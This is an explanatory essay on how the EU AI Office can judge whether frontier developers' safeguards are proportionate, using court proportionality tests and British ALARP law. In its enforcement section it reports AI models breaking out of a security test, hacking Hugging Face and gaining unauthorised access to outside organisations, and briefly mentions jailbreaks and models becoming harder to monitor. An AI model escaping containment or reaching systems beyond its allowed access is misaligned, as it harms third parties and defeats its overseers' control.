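# Judging whether AI developers' safety measures are proportionate to the risk

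## Who has to decide whether an AI developer's safeguards are proportionate?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These three all use safeguards, which are any measures a developer takes to reduce a risk from its model, such as filtering users' requests, restricting who may use the model, or guarding its weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere. Safeguards impose burdens, and a developer could do a little more or a little less of nearly every one. Lawyers call a measure proportionate when its burden is reasonable in relation to what it achieves.

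In the European Union, the developer first decides whether its safeguards are good enough before it releases a model. If it has signed the EU's voluntary code, it also puts its reasons in writing. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then reviews that judgement through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company over its safeguards or take its model off the market, and EU courts can review what the Commission does. Some US laws rely mainly on disclosure rather than requiring a public authority to judge the safeguards.

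### Risk and the cost of reducing it

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so a small chance of an epidemic can outweigh a near-certain nuisance. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 ("the Code") also uses probability and severity. Its safety part appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, and it is almost never zero.

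A filter against biological weapons, for example, is a second program that reads each request before the model answers and blocks those that look like an attempt to make a dangerous virus. The developer pays for computing power every time the filter runs. The filter also turns away some vaccine researchers whose questions resemble an attacker's, and testing it takes engineers weeks, which can delay the model's release. Recital 6 of the Code encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledges that such precision takes more technical work than a blunter method. The risk from requests that the filter misses, such as one that an attacker has split into innocent-looking pieces, is residual risk. A stricter setting would reduce this risk but turn away more researchers.

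### What the AI Act requires

The Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on the "providers" of models "with systemic risk", which in practice means frontier developers. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. According to the definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, systemic risk is a risk specific to the most powerful capabilities of such models. It must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter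 assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

Article 55(1) gives these companies four duties:

- to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether the risks stem from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
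- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
- to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The duty to mitigate has no stated stopping point. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that it is unclear what "assess and mitigate" means in practice. The word "proportionate" does not appear in Article 55, but it does appear in Article 56, which deals with codes of practice. Under Article 56(2)(d), which recital 3 of the Code cites, the assessment and mitigation of systemic risks should be proportionate to the risks. Recital 3 adds that the degree of scrutiny, particularly the detail of a developer's documentation and reporting, should match the risk at each point in the model's life, and that a developer need not repeat an assessment that still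 fits. Recital 3 does not cover what this effort costs the developer, so it leaves open how much cost a given reduction in risk can justify.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, and Meta is the most prominent company that has not (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Companies that do not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of doing so. Article 55 allows developers to rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a formal European technical standard. CSET describes signing as bringing a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a signatory complies with the Act, but Article 55 attaches that presumption to harmonised standards. The AI Office therefore still has to look at signatories'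 safeguards.

### The developer writes the criteria

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a developer sets its own risk acceptance criteria, which are the conditions, written in advance, under which it will treat a model's risk as acceptable. Four risks always need attention: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For these, the criteria are tiers based on measurable levels of what a model can do, and at least one tier must lie above anything the model has reached. For example, a tier for biological risk might begin where a model could guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The developer has to explain how it will use the tiers, justify why that use keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin.

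Under Measure 4.2, a developer may continue to develop, offer or use the model only if it has found the risks acceptable under the criteria. If it has not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the full assessment.

Measure 5.1 covers the safeguards themselves. They must be appropriate, which includes being robust enough against people who try to defeat them. An attacker might jailbreak the model by wording a request to get around its restrictions, or fine-tune it with a little extra training to remove them. Which safeguards are appropriate also depends on how the developer distributes the model. A filter that runs on the company's servers does nothing once anyone can download the weights. The Code lists examples of safeguards, from cleaning the training data to initially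 limiting access to vetted users, but doesn't require any particular one.

Under Measure 7.2, the developer's report to the AI Office, due before the model reaches the market, must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how the developer decided to proceed and whether outsiders had any influence on the decision.

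Under these measures, developers rather than a public authority set the acceptable level of risk. They must set it beforehand, which CSET sees as a check because they then cannot relax it to suit a launch. The check is weaker than that, because the Code lets a developer update its framework, the document that contains the criteria, as long as it records how and why and gives the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of confirming it. A developer can therefore still relax its criteria, but the AI Office will be able to see the change. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three European civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, point out that the most demanding obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

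The AI Office therefore has a harder job than checking a company against a rulebook. If a developer fails its own criteria, the failure is fairly easy to describe. But a developer may also meet its criteria completely because they are lax. The AI Office then has to explain what is wrong with the criteria, with no official figure to compare them to.

### What the Commission can do

Christoph describes the Commission's powers as a series of escalating steps. Article 91 allows it to demand documents and information. If those are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, issues a formal alert about a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The Office can appoint outside experts for this and obtain access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a developer comply with the Act,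 add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool of choice, with the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. Before demanding measures, the AI Office may also open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter without going further.

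*Article 93* lets the European Commission request measures "where necessary and appropriate", which limits excessive demands. Before the Commission can request new safeguards, an evaluation under Article 92 must also have given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The Commission can make a company comply with its obligations without such an evaluation, but that power refers to Articles 53 and 54, which apply to general-purpose models at large, and omits Article 55. Read literally, the text does not let the Commission tell a frontier developer to strengthen a weak virus filter just because the filter falls short of Article 55. The Commission would have to evaluate the model first, although it could fine the company for the breach. Oddly, the text sets no such precondition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, which are much harsher steps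 and are limited only by the words "necessary and appropriate".

A shortage of staff may limit the Commission as much as the law does. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

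### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. More than 30 companies received requests, many of them about copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies before the regulator, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said these questions covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*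 (2026) calls the requests a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

In July OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. At a press briefing on 11 September, a European Commission spokesman said that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) treats this as the first public mention of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

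By mid-October the AI Office had questioned both companies about these incidents. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. Uuk wrote on 24 November that the Commission was asking the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. At that point the Commission was still gathering information, and the civil society letter was urging it to go on to evaluations, market removal and fines.

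Lawyers disagree about whether the powers reach these incidents, because they happened during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who says that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing a product on the market, and that using its powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". The Commission holds that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Article 55 supports the Commission's reading by expressly covering risks that stem from a model's development, as does recital 114, which calls for appropriate measures along the model's entire lifecycle. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports a narrower reading, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping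 before they reach the market. If the narrower reading prevails, the AI Office could judge the filter on a released model but would have much less power to judge the containment of a test environment, which is where the summer's safeguards failed.

### Has the developer done enough, and is the regulator asking too much?

The word "proportionate" covers both questions, and the EU rules contain both. Recital 3 of the Code ties the developer's effort to the size of the risk. A developer that falls short leaves the public under-protected. Gori asked Soares, in connection with EU product liability law, whether it is enough for a company to plead that it never wanted an accident, or whether regulators should assess what it did to prevent one. Under Article 93, the Commission may demand only what is necessary and appropriate. It must respect proportionality in any case, because EU law requires this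 of all the Union's institutions.

Whether a developer has done enough and whether the Commission has demanded too much are separate questions. Suppose that the virus filter lets through one dangerous request in ten, and that an affordable replacement would let through one in a hundred. The developer has probably done too little. But if the Commission recalls the model throughout the EU when the better filter would have dealt with the danger, it has still demanded too much. Alternatively, the Commission might request a small change to the old filter that no court would call excessive but that would leave the public badly exposed. Courts developed their proportionality test to decide whether an authority has gone too far, so a demand that passes it does not show that the safeguards are sufficient. The AI Office has to work out whether a company has done enough before it can frame a demand.

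## How do courts test whether a measure is proportionate?

Courts in many countries decide whether a measure is proportionate using the structured proportionality test. They ask, in this order, whether the measure pursues a legitimate aim, whether it contributes to that aim (suitability), whether a less burdensome measure would achieve the aim equally well (necessity), and whether the benefit justifies the burden (balancing).

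The test normally applies when a public authority has restricted what a person or company may do. If the Commission recalled an AI model, for instance, the developer could ask the EU courts to annul the recall as disproportionate. The authority generally has to justify its measure at every step. In Canada, for example, a government that fails any step has not justified the restriction (Centre for Constitutional Studies, *Oakes test*, 2019). Some lawyers, such as Remien in *Principle of Proportionality* (2012), count only three steps because they treat whether the aim is legitimate as a preliminary question, but they ask the same questions.

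### The four steps

A legitimate aim is a purpose that the law allows the authority to pursue and that matters enough to justify a restriction. Courts assess the aim mostly from documents, such as the text of the measure and the authority's stated reasons for it. Few measures fail this test, because an authority can nearly always name a respectable purpose such as public health. If a measure does fail, the court does not apply the remaining tests.

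The aim still needs careful definition, because the court assesses everything else against it. In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), the UK Supreme Court considered sanctions that Britain imposed after Russia invaded Ukraine. Ministers had frozen the assets of a businessman, Eugene Shvidler, and detained a yacht in London. Neither Shvidler nor the yacht's owner disputed that restraining Russia was a legitimate aim. The court examined the aim anyway, because its importance affects the later steps. If the aim is vital to the country, a less direct connection between it and the measure can be enough.

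A measure is suitable if it contributes to its aim, even if only partly or alongside other measures. The yacht's owner argued that detaining the Phi was vanishingly unlikely to affect the war. The court allowed ministers to rely on the combined effect of all the sanctions, but they still had to show that detaining this yacht made some plausible contribution. The court accepted evidence from officials that hardship among wealthy Russians could weaken support for the regime, although nobody could measure the effect. It set this low standard partly because ministers know more than judges about foreign policy. A recall of an AI model in the EU might still fail to meet it if anyone could already download the weights, since attackers would keep their copies.

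To test necessity, courts compare the measure with alternatives. Feshti and Golemi explain that when several instruments are equally suitable for the objective but restrict people's interests to different degrees, the authority must choose the least restrictive. A less effective alternative does not defeat the measure at this step, however cheap it is. Suppose the Commission asks for a filter that lets through one dangerous request in a hundred, and the developer proposes a cheaper one that lets through five. The Commission's filter passes because the cheaper one does not protect the public equally well. If the developer finds a cheaper filter that also lets through only one in a hundred, the Commission's filter fails.

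The court therefore needs evidence on how well each alternative works and what it costs. In practice, much depends on whether the challenger can name a realistic alternative. In *Shvidler*, the lawyers for the two challengers could not, and the court dealt with necessity in one paragraph.

Whether a measure is necessary also depends on how much protection the authority aims for. In *Lumsdon*, a 2015 British case under EU law, barristers challenged a scheme that required judges to assess criminal advocates. According to Blackstone Chambers, some of whose barristers represented the challengers, the court upheld the scheme because nothing else could reduce the risk to the desired level. If the authority had aimed for less protection, a milder scheme might have been enough. Whoever sets the level of protection can therefore largely decide what is necessary, and the Code leaves much of that choice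 to the developer.

By the balancing step, the court has accepted that the measure works and that nothing milder works as well. It then asks whether the result is worth the burden on the people affected. In 2004, Israel's Supreme Court reviewed the route of the separation barrier near the village of Beit Sourik, where it would cut farmers off from their land. Former security officials had proposed a route that would spare more land. The court accepted the military commander's judgement that this route was less secure, so the army's route passed the necessity step. Much of the army's route then failed at the balancing step, because the security it added over the alternative was small compared with the extra harm to the farmers.

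Courts thus return to the weaker alternative in the final step, balancing, and compare the measure with it. At this step, the developer with the cheaper filter can argue that stopping four more dangerous requests in every hundred is not worth the added cost. That argument may well fail for a filter against biological weapons. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy has expressed this weighing as a formula, but critics doubt that judges can weigh such different things at all.

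When a measure fails, the court normally sets it aside, but what the authority can do next depends on which step of the test it failed. If it failed on suitability, the authority needs a measure that works, or better evidence that the old one does. If it failed on necessity, the authority can usually tell from the ruling which milder measure it should have used. If it failed on balancing, the authority may have to accept less protection than it wanted, because every equally effective measure could be at least as burdensome.

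### From the Prussian police to the EU

The proportionality test grew out of efforts to control the police. In the late nineteenth century, Prussian statutes gave the police broad powers to keep order, and the Prussian Higher Administrative Court began to limit the use of those powers. Its best-known judgment, in 1882, struck down a Berlin police order that restricted the height of buildings around the Kreuzberg, a hill with a war memorial. The police had wanted to protect the view, but the court held that their general powers covered only the prevention of danger. That ruling concerned the aims of police measures, and later judgments also limited how severe those measures could be. The jurist Fritz Fleiner summed up the idea by saying that the police should not shoot at sparrows with cannons.

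After the Second World War, Germany's new Federal Constitutional Court applied the same idea to parliament, requiring statutes that restricted fundamental rights to be proportionate too. Galetta (2021) dates the structured form of the test to that court's pharmacy judgment of 1958.

The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, drew especially on German administrative law. Remien finds an early mention of proportionality in a 1956 judgment, but the court began to use it seriously against European measures only from 1970. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg, developed its own version. Canada's Supreme Court set out its test in 1986, and courts in Israel, South Africa, Hong Kong and elsewhere have since cited it. English judges were slower to adopt the doctrine. Singh (2016), a judge, recalled in a lecture that people hardly dared to name it in English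 law in the 1990s, but by 2016 British courts were applying it daily in human rights cases.

### The pharmacy judgment of 1958

A qualified pharmacist wanted to open a pharmacy in the Bavarian town of Traunreut, which already had one. Bavaria's Pharmacies Act allowed the authorities to license a new pharmacy only if it served the public interest in the supply of medicines. They also had to expect it to be economically viable and not to harm neighbouring pharmacies so much that these could no longer operate properly. The authorities refused the licence, and the pharmacist went to the Constitutional Court.

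Bavaria defended the limit as a protection for public health. It feared that with too many pharmacies, each would earn too little. Struggling pharmacists might then, for example, keep poor stocks, hand out prescription drugs without a prescription or encourage people to take more medicine than they needed.

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *BVerfG 7, 377 Apotheken-decision* (1958) distinguished three levels of restriction on the freedom to choose and practise an occupation. The mildest are rules on how people do their work, which need only sensible reasons of public interest. Personal conditions for entry, such as training and examinations, are stricter, but candidates can meet them by their own efforts, so the conditions need only be in proportion to the goal of having the work done properly. The harshest are conditions that candidates cannot influence, such as whether a town already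 has enough pharmacies, so even a fully qualified person can fail them.

The court accepted that public health was important enough to justify even the harshest kind of restriction, but only against serious dangers that were "provable or highly probable". The legislature also had to show it was highly probable that a milder kind of restriction could not deal with the danger effectively. The judges were generally suspicious of limits on the number of practitioners, because such limits clearly help those already in business and it is hard to see how one more competent practitioner harms the public. Protecting existing businesses from competition could never justify such a limit.

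Bavaria could not show that the danger was likely enough. The court looked at Switzerland, where qualified pharmacists could open pharmacies freely, and found no sign that public health had suffered. Bavaria could also prevent the abuses it feared by milder means: inspecting pharmacies, controlling the manufacture of medicines and restricting their advertising. These measures dealt with bad practice directly, while the licensing limit also kept out good pharmacists. The court therefore struck down the limit mainly because it was unnecessary. According to the court's summary, reproduced in juraexamen.info's *Drei Stufen Theorie*, the constitution required freedom to open pharmacies without such external limits on admission.

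The judgment contains the reasoning behind the four steps of a modern proportionality test, though it does not go through them one by one. It also requires stronger evidence for more severe measures, so the state needs much better proof to shut people out of a trade than to regulate how they work. A regulator choosing between requesting a better filter and recalling an AI model faces a similar range of measures, from mild to severe.

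### Oakes, Fedesa and Bank Mellat

Three later judgments supply the wording that lawyers quote most often in Canada, the EU and the United Kingdom.

| Step | *Oakes* (Canada, 1986) | *Fedesa* (EU, 1990) | *Bank Mellat* (UK, 2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | The objective is pressing and substantial | The legislation pursues its objectives legitimately | The objective is important enough to limit a fundamental right |
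| Suitability | The measure has a rational connection to the objective | The measure is appropriate | The measure has a rational connection to the objective |
| Necessity | The measure impairs the right as little as possible | The measure is the least onerous of the appropriate ones | No less intrusive measure was available |
| Balancing | More severe effects require a more important objective | The disadvantages are not disproportionate to the aims | The measure strikes a fair balance between individual and community |

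In *Oakes*, the police had caught a man with a small amount of hashish oil. Canadian law presumed that anyone who possessed a drug intended to sell it, unless the accused proved otherwise. The Supreme Court agreed that fighting the drug trade was a pressing aim, but the presumption failed at the rational connection step, because possessing a small amount is weak evidence that someone is a dealer. The Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1* describes this step as requiring a causal link between the measure and its objective.

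In *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), an industry federation and several drug companies challenged a ban by the European Community, the EU's predecessor, on five hormones used on livestock. They argued before the Court of Justice of the European Communities that the ban was unenforceable and would create a black market, that informing consumers would calm any fears, and that the traders' losses were excessive. These arguments correspond to suitability, necessity and balancing, and the court rejected all three. On necessity, it held that labels on meat could not achieve the ban's other aims, which included protecting health and removing barriers to trade between countries with different rules. On balancing, it said in one sentence that the aims could justify "even substantial negative financial consequences for certain traders".

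The court deferred to the legislature, asking only whether the hormone ban was "manifestly inappropriate". EU courts can be much stricter with national governments. Germany used to reserve the name "Bier" for beer made from a short list of ingredients, and in 1987 the Court of Justice held that a label would inform consumers well enough. Remien reports that critics see a double standard in how the court treats member states and the EU's own institutions. But the aims of the two measures also differed, since a label can tell drinkers what is in a beer but cannot make hormone rules uniform across Europe.

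The British Treasury barred the whole UK financial sector from dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, to hinder Iran's nuclear weapons programme. The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013) records the bank's estimate that it was losing about $25 million in revenue a year. According to the court's press summary of the case, the majority objected that the Treasury had singled out this bank when any comparable bank posed the same risk. They found the choice irrational and out of proportion to anything it could contribute. Four of the nine judges disagreed because they thought the Treasury had good reasons for not including the other Iranian banks.

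The tests in *Oakes* and *Bank Mellat* protect rights, whereas the test in *Fedesa* applies to any ban on an economic activity. An AI developer in the EU can therefore challenge a measure as disproportionate without first showing that it restricts a fundamental right.

Courts also differ in how strictly they apply the necessity test. Simon Fraser University notes that Canada's Supreme Court modified the *Oakes* test within months, and governments there can now succeed if their measure falls within a range of reasonable alternatives. In *Bank Mellat*, Lord Reed asked whether a milder measure was available "without unacceptably compromising the achievement of the objective". Read literally, this wording lets a court consider a slightly less effective alternative, which makes the test harder for the authority to pass and moves some of the weighing from the balancing step into the necessity step.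 The narrower reading keeps the two steps separate by counting only equally effective alternatives.

Courts differ most on balancing. The British test started with three questions, and the UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) describes how judges added balancing as the fourth after noticing that *Oakes* had included it. In *Lumsdon v Legal Services Board*, Lord Reed and Lord Toulson (2015) observed that the EU's Court of Justice usually asks only about suitability and necessity, but often deals with balancing separately if the parties argue it, as in *Fedesa*. Remien also finds that balancing plays a marginal role there, and that when the court calls something "not disproportionate" it sometimes means that it is necessary. In the filter example, a court that merges necessity and balancing may never say openly whether stopping the last few dangerous requests was worth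 the money.

### Why the order matters

Dieter Grimm, a former judge of Germany's Constitutional Court, compared German and Canadian judgments in a 2007 article. He argues that each step requires a different kind of assessment, and that judges should finish one before starting the next. If they mix the steps, they can rely on considerations they haven't properly examined, and the outcome becomes more arbitrary and harder to predict. In Grimm's account, Canadian judges decide most cases at the necessity step, where they sometimes weigh benefits against burdens without saying so. German judges more often do that weighing in the last step.

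The order also leaves the most contestable step, balancing, until last. Balancing requires a judgement about values, whereas suitability and necessity depend largely on facts, such as whether a filter works and whether a cheaper one works as well. A court that finds a cheaper and equally effective filter can stop there, without deciding how much money a given reduction in risk is worth.

Aharon Barak was president of Israel's Supreme Court when it decided the Beit Sourik case. In *Proportionality* (2012), he defends the structure mainly because it makes judges' reasoning visible. A government that loses can see which step its measure failed and respond. Barak accepts that judges keep some discretion, especially in balancing, but thinks the earlier steps narrow it.

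Lord Sumption, who wrote the leading judgment in *Bank Mellat*, called the steps logically separate but said that they inevitably overlap, because the same facts tend to matter at more than one step. For example, the treatment of the other Iranian banks affected both whether the ban was rational and whether it struck a fair balance. Nine judges applied the same test to the same evidence and split five to four. The test's structure made it possible to see that they disagreed about the reasons for singling out one bank and about how far to trust the Treasury's judgement.

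### Levels of scrutiny in the United States

American courts do a similar job by first choosing a level of scrutiny, based on the right or group of people a law affects. Strict scrutiny, which applies to laws that classify people by race, for example, requires a compelling government interest and a "narrowly tailored" law, meaning one that fits that interest closely and goes no further than it has to. Intermediate scrutiny, which covers laws that treat men and women differently, requires an important interest and a substantial connection to it. Most business regulation faces only rational-basis review, under which any rational link to a legitimate interest is enough. Narrow tailoring resembles necessity, but the American tests have no separate balancing step at the end, and the choice of level often decides the case. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the US Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma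 law that stopped opticians from fitting lenses without a prescription. The justices thought the law might be needless and wasteful in many cases, but left it to the legislature to weigh the advantages and disadvantages. Three years later, the German court examined in detail Bavaria's reasons for limiting pharmacies and rejected them.

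## How must the test change when the question is whether a company has done enough?

The courts' test protects people and companies from a state that does too much. When the AI Office examines a developer's safeguards, it looks for the opposite fault, under-protection, or doing too little against a risk. It can keep the test's four steps, but it has to ask a different question at each, and two questions at the necessity step.

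### Turning the four steps around

A filter against biological weapons clearly has a legitimate aim, but it is harder to decide how ambitious that aim should be. A public authority can fairly set the level of ambition because it acts for the public. Under the Code, developers set it in their own risk acceptance criteria, so the AI Office must first assess whether those criteria allow too much residual risk. Courts usually deal with the aim in a few lines, but a regulator of safeguards could spend much of its time on it.

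At the suitability step, a court asks only whether the state's measure contributes something to the aim. In *Shvidler*, detaining one yacht was enough. By that standard, a filter that stopped one dangerous request in fifty would be suitable. The AI Office also needs to know roughly how much a safeguard reduces the risk, because it will have to compare safeguards with one another and with their cost.

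The necessity test becomes two questions. The developer will ask whether a lighter safeguard would work as well, which courts already ask. The public will ask whether a stronger safeguard is available at an acceptable cost. Courts applying the ordinary test have no reason to consider the second question, because a drug company challenging a ban, for example, gains nothing by arguing that the state could have banned more.

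A developer can pay too much for the protection it provides and still provide too little. Suppose its filter misses ten of every hundred dangerous requests. One supplier sells a cheaper filter that also misses ten, and another sells one that costs slightly more and misses only one. The developer could get the same protection for less money, or much better protection for slightly more.

The public's question, whether a company has done enough, has no natural stopping point, because a stronger safeguard nearly always exists, up to never releasing the model. The regulator therefore has to set one by weighing the cost of the next safeguard against the part of the residual risk it would remove. The developer's past spending is irrelevant, so a company that has already spent €100 million on safeguards should still add another if it is cheap and removes a serious danger.

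Sometimes the burden of every further safeguard outweighs its benefit, but the remaining risk is still too great to accept. Weighing the next safeguard cannot help in that case, and the developer has to hold the model back or restrict it, as Measure 4.2 of the Code requires.

### Who has to prove what

In the ordinary test, the state has to justify its measure. The Commission still has to do this if it recalls a model. If it fines a developer, it has to prove the breach, as EU authorities generally must when they accuse a company of an infringement. Before the Commission takes either step, the developer does most of the explaining. Its report under Measure 7.2 has to justify why the risk is acceptable, and a company that has not signed the Code has to show that it complies by other adequate means.

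In the necessity step, it makes sense for each side to prove its own claim. A developer that wants to use a lighter safeguard should show that it works equally well, because the developer knows its own system best. If the AI Office wants a stronger safeguard, it should name one that exists, just as people who challenge a government measure in court usually have to name a milder alternative.

Either the regulator must still show that the cost of the stronger safeguard is acceptable, or the company must show that it is not. When nobody can measure the risk, whoever has the burden of proof is likely to lose. British safety law puts that burden on the company, while the AI Act doesn't settle who bears it.

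### How courts have reviewed under-protection

Courts have dealt with under-protection before, mostly in cases against governments. In a 1975 abortion case, Germany's Constitutional Court held that the state must actively protect life as well as refrain from taking it. In a second abortion case in 1993, it applied the *Untermaßverbot*, the prohibition of insufficient protection, which requires lawmakers to provide appropriate and effective protection based on careful findings of fact. Lawmakers can choose any measure that gives one person this minimum protection without exceeding what proportionality allows the state to do to another.

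The minimum protection that German constitutional law requires of the state is usually low. In a 1978 case about the Kalkar fast-breeder reactor, the Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that if the law had to exclude every conceivable danger, the state could hardly approve any technology. It concluded that citizens have to live with risks so remote that they lie beyond the limits of practical reason. In its 2021 climate decision, the court said it would find a breach of the duty to protect only if the state had done nothing, if its measures were plainly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fell well short of the goal. It found no such breach, although it faulted the climate law on another ground.

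The European Convention on Human Rights also obliges states to protect life. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher obsessed with a pupil had killed the boy's father. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state is in breach if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person and did not take reasonable steps within their powers. It added that this duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities, and it found no breach of the duty in this case.

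In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey over a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that killed 39 people in the slum below. An expert report had warned of exactly that danger nearly two years earlier. The court requires states to regulate such dangerous activities, including their licensing and supervision.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the right to life requires states to act against a possible existential risk from AI even though scientists do not agree on the nature of the threat. It also argues that designers deserve more blame if they go ahead without being able to predict what their system will do. These arguments go well beyond the two Strasbourg cases, which depended on what the authorities knew about a specific danger. A case in which a regulator ignored a warning about one model's virus filter would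 be much closer to *Öneryıldız*.

The nearest EU precedent is the Paraquat judgment (*Sweden v Commission*, 2007). In 2003 the Commission had added the weedkiller paraquat to the list of substances that pesticides may contain. Sweden objected that workers who sprayed it could absorb more than the legal exposure limit, citing field studies from Guatemala and France. The Commission thought the risk acceptable as long as users followed the instructions.

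The EU's lower court annulled paraquat's approval. It held that solid evidence that reasonably raises doubts about a substance's safety is, in principle, enough to refuse approval, even if scientists remain uncertain. Once Sweden had produced such evidence, the Commission had to establish beyond a reasonable doubt that the restrictions on use would make paraquat meet the legal requirements. The court relied on the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious risk before science has fully established it.

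For more than a decade afterwards, no other challenge of this kind succeeded. France brought one after the Commission relaxed its controls on a group of brain diseases in sheep and goats. It lost because the court found the risk to people low, at some points "extremely low".

The legal exposure limit helped Sweden greatly. The judges could see that the measured exposure exceeded it, so they did not have to decide for themselves how much danger was too much. The AI Act sets no such limit for a model's residual risk. If a member state complained that the Commission had tolerated a weak virus filter, a court would have much less to judge the filter by.

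In all these cases, judges looked for serious failures and left any higher standard to governments and regulators. The AI Office has to go further, because it must tell a company whether a filter that has some effect is good enough.

### ALARP as a working test of "enough"

Since 1949, British law has had a test for whether a company has done enough. It comes from the case of a miner named Edwards, who was killed when a stretch of underground road in a coal mine collapsed. *Case Law* (2011), a revision page for safety students, notes that this stretch had no timber supports, although others did. The National Coal Board argued that supporting every road would cost far too much for the risk involved.

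The regulations required precautions only as far as they were "reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith explained that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner escapes liability only by proving a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk trivial compared with the sacrifice. The Board had not shown this, and it lost. According to another passage, which pipeline operators quote in UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), the greater the risk, the less weight the cost carries.

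The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 made reasonable practicability the general standard for British employers, and it protects the public as well as workers. Risk specialists call the standard ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Even in a criminal trial, the company has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The House of Lords confirmed this in *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990). It also held that the likelihood of the accident counts in deciding what is reasonably practicable, so an employer need not spend heavily on a remote danger.

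*ALARP "at a glance"*, staff guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says a company should adopt every measure that would reduce the risk, except those whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is clearly grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is clearly not. Under ALARP, a company can reject a measure only if it costs far more than it is worth, whereas in ordinary cost-benefit analysis any excess cost is enough.

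Inspectors rarely do this weighing themselves. They normally compare the company's precautions with good practice, which means standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law after discussion with employers, unions and others. A company may use a different method if it shows that the method controls the risk at least as well. If a few employers adopt a stricter standard as best practice, HSE's staff may not enforce it against the rest until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice.

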